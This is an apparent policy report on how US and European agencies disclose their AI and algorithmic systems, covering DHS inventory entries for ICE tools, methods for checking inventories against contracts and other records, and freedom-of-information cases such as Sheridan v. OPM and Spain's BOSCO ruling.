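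404 Media's *‘ELITE’* describes a much larger role for the tool. It reports, based on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, that ELITE maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a confidence rating for the person's address. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces a passage from the user guide that calls ELITE a "targeting tool" for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". In testimony about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer said agents had used the app to find "target-rich" areas, according to Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, which summarizes 404 Media's reporting.

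Both accounts could be accurate, because DHS is describing the language models and its critics are describing the whole app. OMB's instruction to evaluate "the AI's specific output" gives DHS some support. If the map and the confidence score are ordinary software using addresses from other agencies, AI may be a small part of ELITE. But DHS doesn't mention the map or the confidence score in the entry, so a reader can't tell whether AI produces either.

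DHS also describes ELITE's output in two ways. In the outputs field, it says ELITE produces "enriched leads", which officers share to coordinate operations, but in its justification, it says the outputs are only addresses. A lead is harder to dismiss as data entry than an address, because it gives officers a reason to go somewhere.

DHS's argument about full investigations also applies better to an arrest than to the choice of where to send officers. Choosing a neighborhood is itself an action, and it can affect the civil liberties of everyone officers stop there. The Woodburn testimony is good evidence that the app contributed to such a choice at least once, but it doesn't show that the addresses extracted by AI changed which area agents chose. To find out, an investigator would need to know which points on the Woodburn map came from the language models, and whether agents would have chosen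 the same area without those points.

### Hurricane Score

ICE began using Hurricane Score in 2019 on people it monitors through electronic check-ins instead of detaining them. DHS's 2025 entry, *Hurricane Score*, describes a model trained on past cases that scores people from 1 to 5 on how likely they are to abscond. Officers could consider the score when deciding whether to tighten or loosen monitoring. Fortune (2024) put enrollment in the wider program at nearly 200,000.

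Mijente's *Automating Deportation* (2024) described Hurricane Score and another tool as making decisions about release from detention or the terms of electronic monitoring. Hysen (2024), DHS's chief AI officer, replied that December in *AI at DHS* that the score informed officers but did not make or suggest decisions. He still classified it as rights-impacting because it was one of many factors in those decisions. DHS later cited the existence of other factors as a reason not to label ELITE high-impact. Hysen had interpreted "principal basis" more broadly, although the rule's wording had hardly changed.

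His classification led to a test of the score for bias. A review found that ICE's earlier testing was insufficient, so Hysen's team worked with ICE to compare scores with actual absconding by age, gender and nation of origin. He reported that the score showed no demographic bias but didn't publish the figures. The score had been in use for more than five years by then, which is a good reason to classify such systems early.

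Das and colleagues found that the 2025 entry describes the system differently. In 2024 ICE named false positives and bias as risks, but in 2025 it named only false positives. It also dropped country of origin from the list of demographic inputs. Either ICE removed country of origin from the model, in which case Hysen's bias test covered an earlier version, or at least one of the entries is wrong.

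ICE's answer about appeals also changed. In 2024 it reported an established process for contesting an outcome. In 2025 it chose an option stating that "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" precluded an appeal. Das and colleagues summarize this as an appeal precluded by law, but the option also covers practical obstacles, and OMB no longer asked for an explanation. OMB had also reworded the question, so ICE may have changed its answer without taking away any right people had before.

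The description of the score as "one of many factors" was new to the entry, but Hysen had said the same thing a year earlier. The new wording is therefore weak evidence that ICE had changed its view of the score's role.

### The July 2026 update

ICE retired Hurricane Score in July 2026, when DHS published a revised inventory more than three months after the deadline for safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes a Brookings Institution researcher who guessed that the score had not helped as ICE intended. ICE may instead have replaced it or dropped it for another reason. OMB requires agencies to list a retired use in only one more annual inventory.

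FedScoop compared the update with the January version and found that Customs and Border Protection had moved an identity tool for travelers from high-impact to the middle category. The agency gave no reason and erased the safeguard answers it had already supplied. DHS did explain why it downgraded the Consular Consolidated Database, describing it as an advanced search function for visa records. An outsider can check that explanation against how the database is used, which includes immigration officers using its face recognition to detect fraud.

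ICE changed its license-plate tool's status back to pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard answers, all of which had been "in-progress". ICE may have scaled the tool back, which would make the new label correct, or it may have changed only the label. Relabeling would exempt a working tool from the safeguards as long as the chief AI officer certified it as a pilot of limited scale and duration. ICE gave no reason for the change, and the inventory doesn't include the number of officers who use the tool.

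The update also corrected some earlier entries. ICE now listed its language translation service as deployed since June 2025, although it had called the service "pre-deployment" in January. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. He also noted that ICE had been using a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. The Transportation Security Administration raised the classification of a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and supplied answers about safeguards, which Bowman called more honest. He gave DHS credit for revisiting its inventory instead of leaving it unchanged for a year.

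### Would better records help?

Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers, a log of changes to entries and questions, and an explanation each time a use enters or leaves the top category. They also want agencies to mark each blank as unanswered, pending, withheld or no longer required, and to describe the conditions under which people review outputs.

Requiring public identifiers would take OMB little work, because its form already includes them and it already forbids agencies to reuse those of retired systems. OMB would only have to stop letting agencies delete them from public files. Merged entries would also need links to the old ones. DHS has shown this is possible, since Hysen published both old numbers and the new one when the department combined two cybersecurity entries in 2024. But an identifier only helps a reader find the older entry. Hurricane Score was numbered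 DHS-2408 in both versions, and DHS still did not explain the changes.

A change log would have shown the erased answers about the traveler identity tool without anyone having to save the January file. It could also record changes to the questions, which would help with cases like the appeal answer. It would not show whether the old or the new answer was true.

Requiring reasons would help most with uses that agencies reclassify directly as "not high-impact". For the middle category, OMB already requires agencies to document and publish their reasons, so the missing explanation for the traveler tool is mainly an enforcement problem. The Justice Department's 32 identical sentences show how easily an agency can meet the requirement without saying anything about a particular system.

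A reason for a risk classification is useful if it includes the conditions that would make it wrong. Hysen gave such a reason in 2024 for the border surveillance towers, which use AI to tell people from other objects. He decided they were not rights-impacting because agents reviewed every alert before acting. He said his view would change if the AI predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or if an alert sent agents out automatically. A journalist or auditor could check both conditions.

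Hysen also ordered Customs and Border Protection to apply the safeguards to the towers anyway, because of public interest in them. OMB could go further and require agencies to answer the safeguard questions for every deployed use in the middle category. Agencies could then no longer avoid those questions by moving a system there. The extra work would be modest, since the category had only 110 entries in 2025 and some were not yet deployed.

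## Checking an inventory against independent evidence

Even if OMB adopted all of these changes, agencies would still write their own inventories. To find what an agency left out, an outsider needs an independent trace, which is evidence of a system's existence or use that somebody produced for another purpose. An invoice is one example, because the contractor sends it to get paid. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) describes an older example from 1954, when the economist Armen Alchian used public share prices to work out that lithium was the fusion fuel in the new hydrogen bomb.

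A trace of an AI system in another document is useful because leaving the system out would usually have defeated that document's purpose. It is not independent verification, though, since the agency often wrote the document and holds the original.

### What each kind of trace shows

Contracts and payment records show what an agency bought, from whom and when. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) draws on contracting records and news reports about ICE's search for people it wants to deport. ICE hired 13 companies to locate them using commercial data and AI-assisted research, and each company may receive up to 50,000 cases a month. But a contract doesn't show whether staff used the software. It may not mention AI, as the IRS found, and software that an agency built itself or tried for free may have no contract.

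Contracts can also be hard to match to inventory entries. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* counts 445 high-impact systems, but only 115 of them have anything in the vendor name field, and some of those entries are placeholders such as "Law Enforcement Sensitive". *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security’s AI Inventory* (Shah, 2025) reports that some contract numbers in the DHS inventory matched no procurement order.

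A privacy impact assessment describes how a system collects, uses and shares personal information. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to complete one before a new system that handles such information goes live. EPIC (2023) points out that many government AI systems, including fraud detection and face surveillance, rely on personal data and so raise the concerns that these assessments are meant to address. An assessment can be good evidence for a role claim, because it describes what information goes into the system and what staff do with it. Assessments don't cover AI that uses no personal data, and they may not cover AI that an agency adds to a system it assessed years ago.

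The lack of an assessment is weak evidence that a system isn't running. According to Mackler, US Citizenship and Immigration Services expanded Asylum Text Analytics nationwide before anyone had approved an assessment of the tool, which flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny. An earlier document may still exist. IAPP's *Can the private sector catch up with government privacy assessments* explains that federal staff first complete a "privacy threshold analysis", which determines whether they need a full assessment or a public notice.

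That public notice is a system-of-records notice, which the Privacy Act of 1974 requires when an agency keeps records that it looks up by a person's name or another identifier. The notice covers the records, not the software that reads them. In the invented fraud score example, the agency would already have a notice for its claims database and might not change it after buying the software. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so notices are a less reliable guide to systems used on other immigrants.

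Agencies must also file an information-collection request with OMB before asking ten or more members of the public the same questions. A request could show that an agency plans to ask claimants for a selfie, which would be a reason to ask about face recognition. These requests would not help identify AI that runs on information the agency already has or buys from a data broker.

Internal lists are the most direct evidence of which AI systems an agency uses, because agencies compile them to track their own systems. Outsiders rarely see one without an audit, a leak or a lawsuit. An internal list can also omit the same systems as the public list, as when the IRS left ID.me's AI off both.

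### Matching traces to entries

According to Das and colleagues, *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (Emma Lurie and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI inventory with system-of-records notices and information-collection requests, and matched the inventory's 2024 entries to those for 2025. Lurie and colleagues found that systems are hard to follow through these records because there are no permanent identifiers, the records describe systems at different levels of detail, and the inventory comes out only once a year.

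For the fraud score, the contract might use the product's brand name, the privacy assessment might cover the whole claims platform, and the inventory might list the score as "payment integrity analytics". One assessment could then correspond to six inventory entries or to none. An assessment published in February could also cover a system that won't enter the inventory until the following January. Counting unmatched documents would therefore overstate the number of missing systems.

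The inventory form includes some fields that help with matching. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists vendor names, links to privacy assessments and the name of the system that holds the "authorization to operate", a security approval. The system name is particularly useful because one approval can cover several AI uses, and security staff use the name in their own paperwork. Das and colleagues found 231 linked uses for which agencies had to give the system name in both 2024 and 2025. Agencies gave it in both years for 212 uses and only in 2024 for the other 19.

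### The counts for ICE and Customs and Border Protection

Internal DHS records that advocacy groups won in a lawsuit can be compared with the public inventory. Mackler reports that ICE was operating roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. The same set of records lists about 75 AI systems at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), 62 of them active. CBP's public inventory page later listed roughly 60 active uses.

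ICE's internal list had 42 tools and its public inventory had 23 entries, so at least 19 tools were missing if each should have had its own entry. The number would be higher if some of the public entries weren't on the internal list. The public count is more than half the internal count, though Mackler writes of agencies that disclose "only a small fraction" of their AI tools.

ICE may have adopted some of the tools after DHS last updated its inventory, which would be an innocent explanation for at least part of the gap. The next deadline, according to OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, was December 16, 2024. DHS then published an inventory of almost 200 uses, which Shah calls its most complete. If timing explains the whole gap, every missing ICE tool should appear in that later inventory, unless ICE had stopped using it.

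The internal list and the DHS inventory may also differ because ICE counted products while DHS counted uses, or because the internal list included research projects or common commercial software that agencies could leave out of their inventories. DHS and ICE may also have disagreed about what counts as AI. Shah, whose organization, Just Futures Law, was one of the groups that sued, found that DHS had marked some entries "retired" because it had decided they were not AI. ICE could have kept using such a tool, and an internal list could still have included it.

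Exemptions for sensitive systems are a less convincing explanation for the whole gap, because DHS's inspector general found 66 uses that the department had withheld without formal justification. That finding doesn't show how many of the 66 belonged to ICE, or whether they were on ICE's list in May 2024.

For CBP, the difference nearly disappears when only active systems are counted, 62 against 60. But the two counts come from different times, and similar totals don't mean that the lists match. CBP could have retired 15 of the 62 systems, started using 13 others, and published a complete and accurate list of 60. It could also have added 13 new systems to the list and left off 15 that were still active.

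The ICE figures are good evidence that the public inventory was a poor guide to what ICE was using, but weaker evidence that ICE or DHS broke the reporting rules 19 times. To show 19 violations, an investigator would have to identify each missing tool and establish that ICE was using it on the date the inventory covered, that it met the definition of AI then in force, and that no exemption applied.

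Shah wrote in April 2025 that DHS had shut down Asylum Text Analytics by the end of 2024, but Mackler described it in the present tense in August 2026. Old training materials can't show whether the tool was still in use in 2026, but an invoice for running it that year, or a log of an application it flagged then, would show that it was.

### Estimating what neither list contains

Comparing two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of how many systems are on neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

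Suppose an agency's inventory has 40 systems, and a journalist compiles a separate list of 30 from contracts and privacy assessments. Twenty systems are on both. The inventory therefore contains 20 of the journalist's 30 systems, or two thirds. If it also contains two thirds of all the agency's systems, its 40 entries imply a total of 60. In general:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of systems on both, and N is the estimated total. The two lists together name 50 different systems (40 plus 30, minus the 20 counted twice), so by this estimate about 10 are on neither.

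The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. Secret systems break this assumption. Suppose the agency also has 25 systems that it hides from the public and pays for through a classified budget. The true total is 85, but neither list has changed, so the estimate is still 60. No statistical adjustment to these two lists can recover the 25, because the lists contain no information about them.

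The estimate can also be too low when no system is completely secret. Suppose an agency has 100 systems, half of them prominent and half obscure, and each list includes 80 percent of the prominent systems and 20 percent of the obscure ones. Each list then has 50 systems, and if the lists are otherwise unrelated, about 34 systems will be on both. The formula gives an estimate of 74 systems, because the prominent ones produce most of the overlap and make both lists look more complete than they are. Real traces probably have this problem, since a large purchase is more likely to have a public contract, a privacy assessment and an inventory entry.

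Mistakes in matching usually push the estimate the other way. If the journalist fails to recognize five of the 20 shared systems because they have different names, the estimate rises from 60 to 80.

Das and Guha's comparison of national registers with the Public Sector Tech Watch database shows how much this can matter. They did not estimate totals, but the formula gives the following results from their figures:

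| Country | National register | Database | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 242 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 565 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,993 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 28,131 |

The British and Dutch totals are not credible estimates. There are so few matches that finding one Das and Guha missed would lower the British total by more than 400. If the lists cover different kinds of systems, there is also no single total for the formula to estimate.

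Norway's figure is more plausible, but its lists don't fully meet the assumption either. Pilots made up 68.8 percent of the database's Norwegian records that matched the national register and 35.3 percent of those that didn't. Those shares imply that the register contained about 85 percent of the database's pilots but only 58 percent of its other systems.

The method would not help estimate ICE's total from the 42 tools on its internal list and the 23 in the public inventory. DHS probably drew the public entries from what ICE reported internally, so the two lists are not independent. If all 23 public entries were on the internal list, the formula would give a total of exactly 42, however many tools ICE had failed to record.

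A better second list would come from outside the agency. Das and colleagues cite a 2020 census, taken before the inventory requirement existed, that found 157 AI uses across 64 of 142 federal agencies. In a student research poster, Fu (2023) identified 753 uses in public sources at 87 of 239 agencies. However, Fu's total includes entries from the agencies' own inventories, so a researcher would have to remove those before using it as a second list.

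Fu found that four agencies' inventories included a total of 182 uses that were not on AI.gov, the government's central AI website at the time. The Department of Energy accounted for 117 of them, the same number that GAO counted as unpublished. Some of the uses in GAO's count may therefore have been public already, but hard to find.

### AI-written text in public documents

Some AI use leaves traces in an agency's publications. Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for AI-written text in 3,068 documents from four US and six Chinese sources. They collected up to 100 documents per source for each of 2021, 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026. The 2021 documents served as a baseline because they came out before ChatGPT and similar tools were widely available.

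They used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a document into passages, classifies each one, and reports the fraction that appears to be AI-generated. An average score of 0.10 could mean that one document in ten was entirely AI-written, or that a tenth of every document was.

Scores were near zero for every source in 2021. By 2026 the average was 0.05 for the US sources and 0.07 for the Chinese ones, and four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. China's internet regulator scored 0.13 and its science ministry 0.11. The highest US scores were 0.10 for *Military Review*, a US Army journal, and 0.08 for news from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The DARPA result is weak because it rests on 13 documents and its margin of error includes zero.

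The two US sources with the highest scores are both part of the Defense Department, which doesn't have to list its AI uses individually. Text detection can therefore find signs of AI use that the inventory doesn't cover. But serving officers and outside researchers write most of the essays in *Military Review*, and an author could have used a chatbot at home. A high score for the journal shows that some contributors probably use AI, but not that the Army has deployed a system.

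Low scores are also hard to interpret. Atkinson and O'Bryan found no signal in news from the White House science office, but they had only five of its documents from 2026. The finding for AI-related documents in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, is firmer because it is based on 86 documents. Even so, staff could have used AI for research or summaries and written the final text themselves.

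The near-zero scores for 2021 suggest that Pangram rarely mistakes ordinary official prose for AI writing. They don't show how much AI text it misses, particularly text that someone has paraphrased. Detectors' accuracy can also vary by language and type of document, and Pangram has had little independent testing on Chinese. The company helped fund the study, although Atkinson and O'Bryan cite independent evaluations that rate its detector as the strongest commercial one.

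Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend using the scores to decide where to look more closely, for example through interviews or searches of procurement records. A rising score would be a good reason to question an agency that says its staff don't use AI to write. The method can't find systems that produce no prose, such as the invented fraud score.

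## What freedom-of-information law can reach

An outsider can learn which system to ask about from contracts, privacy assessments and similar records, but usually has to request the test report or the code itself from the agency. In the United States, the main tool for this is the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal executive agencies but not Congress, the courts or state governments. Requesters don't have to give a reason, and advocacy groups have used the law to sue ICE, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the housing department and the State Department.

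### A request from start to finish

*Sheridan v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, is one of the few rulings on a request for an agency's code. Ronald Sheridan, who represented himself, asked for the source code of e-QIP, the website where applicants for federal jobs filled in background-investigation forms. The agency was then carrying out more than two million of these investigations a year.

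A FOIA request has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them. On April 15, 2015, Sheridan asked for e-QIP's source code and its design and operations documents. Someone asking about the invented fraud score should give the product's name, the contract number, the office and the dates, because a search for "AI" might miss the records. Small wording differences can matter. A case digest from the American Society of Access Professionals (ASAP, 2025) describes a requester who asked an energy regulator for text messages containing certain words. The judge let the regulator treat each message as a separate record because the request had not mentioned conversations.

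Courts then require the agency to make a good-faith search, using methods that could reasonably be expected to find the records, but it doesn't have to search every records system it has. A reply of "no records" is therefore weak evidence that the agency doesn't use a particular AI system.

The agency has 20 working days to decide what it will release, and can take 10 more in unusual circumstances. The records may arrive after that decision. OPM missed the deadline and did not answer two emails from Sheridan asking for an update.

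An agency can withhold a record only under one of nine exemptions. Since 2016 it must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids the release. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. Sometimes an agency gives a Glomar response, neither confirming nor denying that a record exists, so the request leaves any claim about the record's existence untested.

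A requester can appeal within the agency, which again has 20 working days to respond. Sheridan treated OPM's silence as a refusal and appealed in February 2016. OPM did not formally answer the appeal either, so he sued in April.

In court, the agency has to justify what it withholds, and the judge decides the matter afresh. OPM now reported that it had found 3,241 files of source code, a 79-page design manual and a 109-page operations manual, but it refused to release any of them.

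Agencies often support such a refusal with a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record with the exemption and the reason. It is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision. For the fraud score, an entry might be "validation report by outside firm, 22 pages, June 3, withheld in full, Exemption 5". If the score went live in February and this was the only outside test, the date in the index is enough to refute the claim that it was tested before launch. A sworn declaration can replace an index, as it did in Sheridan's case.

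Under the statute, judges can "order the production of any agency records improperly withheld" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2020). Sheridan lost in September 2017, almost two and a half years after his request. Requesters may not be able to keep the records they receive. According to ASAP (2026), a judge ruled in July 2025 that the federal firearms agency, ATF, could take back information it had released by mistake. An appeal was pending in January 2026.

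### What counts as a record

FOIA covers records that an agency created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. OPM accepted that its source code was a record, and the judge noted that courts in Washington had treated computer program files as records since at least 1993. In 1998, however, a California court decided that videoconferencing software from an Energy Department laboratory was not a record. An agency could therefore still argue that its software is not a record, particularly if the software is general-purpose and reveals little about the agency's work. Like code, model weights (the numbers that a program learns from past cases) are files that determine the result, so they should also count as records.

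Control of the records is likely to be a bigger obstacle. If the contractor runs the fraud score on its own servers and sends the agency only the results, the agency may have neither the code nor the weights. The Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that FOIA did not reach a private grantee's research data that the agency had a right to obtain but had never obtained. Requesters do better when an agency has closely supervised the work, which is why an appeals court in *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996) treated data tapes held by a contractor as agency records. OMB's advice on how to test software without access to its code suggests that some agencies don't have the code for the software they use.

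Code is often not the most useful thing to request:

| Item | What it could show about the fraud score | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether a score of 80 stops a payment automatically | The contractor holds it, or it is a trade secret |
| Model weights | How much a new bank account adds to the score | The same, plus the risk that fraudsters will use them |
| Training data | Which past cases the software learned from | Claimants' privacy |
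| Validation report | Whether the test came before launch, and its results | Internal deliberation |
| Contract | What the agency bought, and whether it may inspect the code | Confidential prices and technical details |
| Logs | How long payments stop before a caseworker opens the file | Claimants' privacy |

The logs and the validation report would be more useful than the code for checking the agency's claims about the caseworkers' role, the score's accuracy and the outside test.

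### Queries on a database

An agency does not have to create a record to satisfy a request, so a requester can't make it write an explanation of the fraud score, for example. The rule is harder to apply to databases, because the answer to a simple question may be spread over thousands of rows that nobody has put in one document.

In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice* (2021), a news organization wanted to know how many of the guns ATF traced had once belonged to law enforcement agencies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that querying a database for a subset of its data does not create a new record. A contrary rule would have let agencies put much information out of reach by storing it electronically.

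In 2023 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, went further and required ICE to replace exempt identification numbers with substitute codes, so that requesters could tell which rows concerned the same person. Other laws can still restrict what agencies release from a database. FOIA Advisor describes a December 2023 ruling, *Lindsay-Poland v. DOJ*, in which a California judge found that a restriction on firearms data had an exception for statistical totals. The requester could use the exception because he counted as a representative of the news media.

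These decisions help in checking role claims. A journalist could ask how many payments the agency held last year and how many days passed before a caseworker opened each file, since a query would retrieve both from existing timestamps. FOIA can also reach measurements the agency has already made of its software, but a journalist could not use it to require new ones, such as scores for 100 made-up claims. Nor could any query find the 200 frauds that the software missed, because the agency has no record of them.

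### Trade secrets and confidential business information

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. Until 2019, when a company had been required to submit commercial or financial information, courts generally let the agency withhold it only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to collect. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount that each store received in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

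A contractor's code will often meet that standard. The agency can argue that the company has never shown the code to its competitors, that the contract promises confidentiality, and that good companies will stop selling to the government if a rival can get their product with a FOIA request. The last point is serious because agencies would then have to build the software themselves or buy from the companies still willing to sell to them.

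A requester's best reply is that much of the useful material didn't come from the contractor. Agency staff chose the cut-off of 80 and recorded what caseworkers did, so neither is information "obtained from a person" outside the government. Exemption 4 also wouldn't apply to code that agency employees wrote. If the contractor's test report contains a description of the algorithm and a table of false positives, the requester can ask for the table alone. The requester can also argue that releasing an error rate would cause none of the harm the exemption is meant to prevent. This argument is less certain, because courts have disagreed since *Argus Leader* about what harm an agency must foresee, and a company can lose business over an embarrassing error rate.

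### Internal deliberation

Exemption 5 covers several kinds of internal documents. The part most relevant to algorithms protects advice and opinions that staff exchange before the agency makes a decision. A typical example would be an analyst's memo recommending that the agency delay the fraud score because it flags too many recent immigrants.

Agencies argue that staff will not write such memos if they expect to read them in a newspaper. This argument has some force for AI, because safeguards depend on people being willing to record a system's problems. The Supreme Court also supported agencies in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), when it protected draft opinions on a proposed rule even though they turned out to be the agency's last opinions on that version. Courts also sometimes treat an outside consultant's advice as internal, so the testing firm's report could fall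 under Exemption 5 as well.

The exemption for internal deliberations generally doesn't protect facts that the agency can separate from the advice. An agency may be able to withhold an analyst's recommendation but still have to release the number of immigrants flagged. An agency can also lose the protection if it expressly adopts a report as the reason for its decision. Monitoring reports written after launch are harder to withhold unless they contributed to a later decision, such as renewing the contract. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington required agencies to explain concretely how releasing the particular kind of material would impede their deliberations. A general statement that staff would become less candid is not enough.

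### Law-enforcement techniques

Exemption 7(E) is probably the hardest for requesters to overcome. It protects information compiled for law enforcement purposes that would disclose investigative techniques and procedures, or guidelines whose release could help people get around the law. "Law enforcement" includes civil enforcement and crime prevention, so a benefits agency could use the exemption to withhold information about a fraud score.

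The agency's best argument for withholding scoring rules is that people will change their behavior to avoid detection. If changing a bank account twice adds 40 points and changing it once adds none, anyone who knows this will change it once. FOIA Advisor reports that a Massachusetts judge privately read the disputed pages and let DHS withhold its detailed criteria for identifying gangs and gang members. Similar criteria in a scoring model would presumably get the same protection.

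OPM made this argument about e-QIP. Its official said that the code revealed what information triggers further investigation and which fields the system compares to find inconsistencies. He also said hackers could use the code to attack the system or build a convincing imitation. Sheridan replied that the forms were already public and that e-QIP seemed only to collect the answers. He also submitted a declaration from a security professional at NASA, who saw no significant difference in risk, and pointed out that hackers had already broken into OPM's systems without the code.

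Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, now on the Supreme Court, called these arguments "entirely rational" but ruled for OPM. Under appeals court precedent, an agency only has to show logically how release might create a risk. She thought the most natural reading of the exemption did not require agencies to show any risk for techniques and procedures, but she applied the test anyway. Sheridan also argued that some of the 3,241 files must be harmless. OPM answered that even ordinary-looking screens would help someone imitate the site, and the judge accepted that.

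The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and e-QIP was an unusually sensitive system. For the fraud score, a requester could accept that the weights stay secret and ask only for the date of the outside test and the share of flagged claims that were honest, neither of which would help a fraudster much.

Courts also disagree about which records fall under Exemption 7. In *Buckley v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Anand, Fletcher and colleagues asked the Supreme Court whether the exemption covers everything a law enforcement agency compiles, even for purposes other than law enforcement. Some appeals courts require a connection between the record and a legitimate law enforcement purpose, while the Second Circuit does not. Under the Second Circuit's rule, the FBI could invoke Exemption 7 for software that schedules its employees' leave, although it would still have to show one of the harms the exemption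 lists.

### Why FOIA judges seldom decide how a system works

Most FOIA cases end without a trial. The agency submits a sworn declaration from an official who knows the records, and the judge presumes that the official made it in good faith. To overcome the presumption, the requester needs contrary evidence or a clear inconsistency in the declaration. Most requesters have neither, because they haven't seen the records.

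Sheridan and OPM disagreed about whether e-QIP analyzed applicants' answers or just passed them on. The judge accepted the official's statement that the code would reveal how OPM analyzed the data. She did not examine the software or hear rival experts testify about it. Although her decision is good authority on what OPM could withhold, it is poor evidence of what e-QIP did.

Judges have good reasons to be cautious. Agencies know more than judges do about attacks on their own systems. Jackson quoted another judge, who wrote in an earlier case that "judges are not cyber specialists". A judge who orders the release of dangerous code also can't undo the damage, and holding a full trial over every request would make a slow process slower.

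Judges can choose to read disputed records in private, as the Massachusetts judge did. They can also find that the written evidence does not fully resolve a dispute, as a judge in Washington did in 2017 over the structure of two ICE databases. But they are deciding whether the agency must release a record, so they can rule that a validation report is exempt without asking whether the validation was any good. If the agency loses, the requester gets the report but still has to find out whether it is correct.

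### The French rule on source code

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 added source code to the administrative documents that people can request. Exceptions include the security of information systems and the intellectual property of outside owners. The Act also gives people the right to learn what rules an algorithm applied in a decision about them and how much it contributed to that decision. This information would help them check an agency's claim about the role its AI system plays.

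*The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by the advocacy group Free Software Foundation Europe, cautions that French courts have still blocked access in some cases. The best-known case concerns Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions. The government published the platform's central code, but universities could use their own tools to rank applicants. A students' union asked one university for its tool, and in 2019 France's highest administrative court rejected the request because a special law on admissions limited that information to applicants. The Constitutional Council upheld the restriction in 2020 but required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round and state how far they had used algorithms.

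### BOSCO and the errors Civio alleged

Spain's courts have gone further in a dispute over BOSCO, the software that decides who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. An applicant's electricity supplier enters the household's details on a government platform. BOSCO checks them and returns a green or red flag, which the supplier must follow. It gives no reasons for a red flag. BOSCO applies rules that officials wrote, so it would probably not count as AI under OMB's definition. For the same reason, its code is more informative than that of a learned model, whose weights determine much of the result.

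Civio, a Madrid nonprofit that investigates public bodies, began receiving calls from people who said BOSCO had wrongly rejected them. FSFE describes one of them, a retired widow who applied on the basis of her income. BOSCO rejected her automatically, although her status should have qualified her even if her income was over the limit. Civio also alleged that BOSCO required large families to give a consent that the regulations did not mention. *Preguntas frecuentes*, guidance from the ministry (MITECO), states that suppliers do not check these families' income for the ordinary discount, so consent to an income check would have served little purpose.

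Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount. Civio blamed the software, but also a complicated application process and a lack of information, so the gap does not show how often BOSCO was wrong.

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, the source code then in use, and anything else that would show how it worked. The ministry did not reply. Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which in February 2019 ordered the release of everything except the code. The council rejected the ministry's security arguments but accepted that intellectual property protected the code.

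The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases showing how it should treat different applicants. Civio reported that these documents showed BOSCO turning down eligible people, and it worked with officials to correct the problems. It still wanted the code so that it could look for others. Since the documents gave Civio much of what it wanted, requesters have good reason to ask for specifications and test cases even when they expect to be refused the code.

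### The BOSCO judgment

Two lower courts ruled against Civio, in 2021 and 2024. The first court thought the two documents were enough to show how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly. It added that when BOSCO lacked the data to decide, the applicant was asked for documents rather than refused. Both courts relied on a government official who warned that attackers could use undiscovered flaws in the code to access data on disability or gender violence, or to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre reported that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

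The Supreme Court reversed those rulings in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). However, it rejected Civio's argument that the code was in effect a legal rule and so could not be anyone's intellectual property, holding that BOSCO was a computer program protected by copyright. It also had to accept the lower courts' finding that release would create some security risk, because it could not reconsider the facts.

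Civio won because Spanish law requires judges to weigh the harm from release against the public interest in access. The judges reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and protect their investment, which matters much less when a ministry writes a program for its own public duties. They suggested reducing the remaining risk with conditions, such as a ban on sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality. The right of access they recognized may therefore not include a right to publish.

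On security, they reasoned that if a risk common to all source code justified secrecy, nobody could ever obtain any source code. The code contained no applicants' data, and outside scrutiny might expose flaws that the ministry could then fix. They weighed this uncertain risk against the importance of the discount to poor households, the lack of reasons given for rejections, and the repetition of any error in the program across many applications. They also noted that Spain had no independent authority to check such software.

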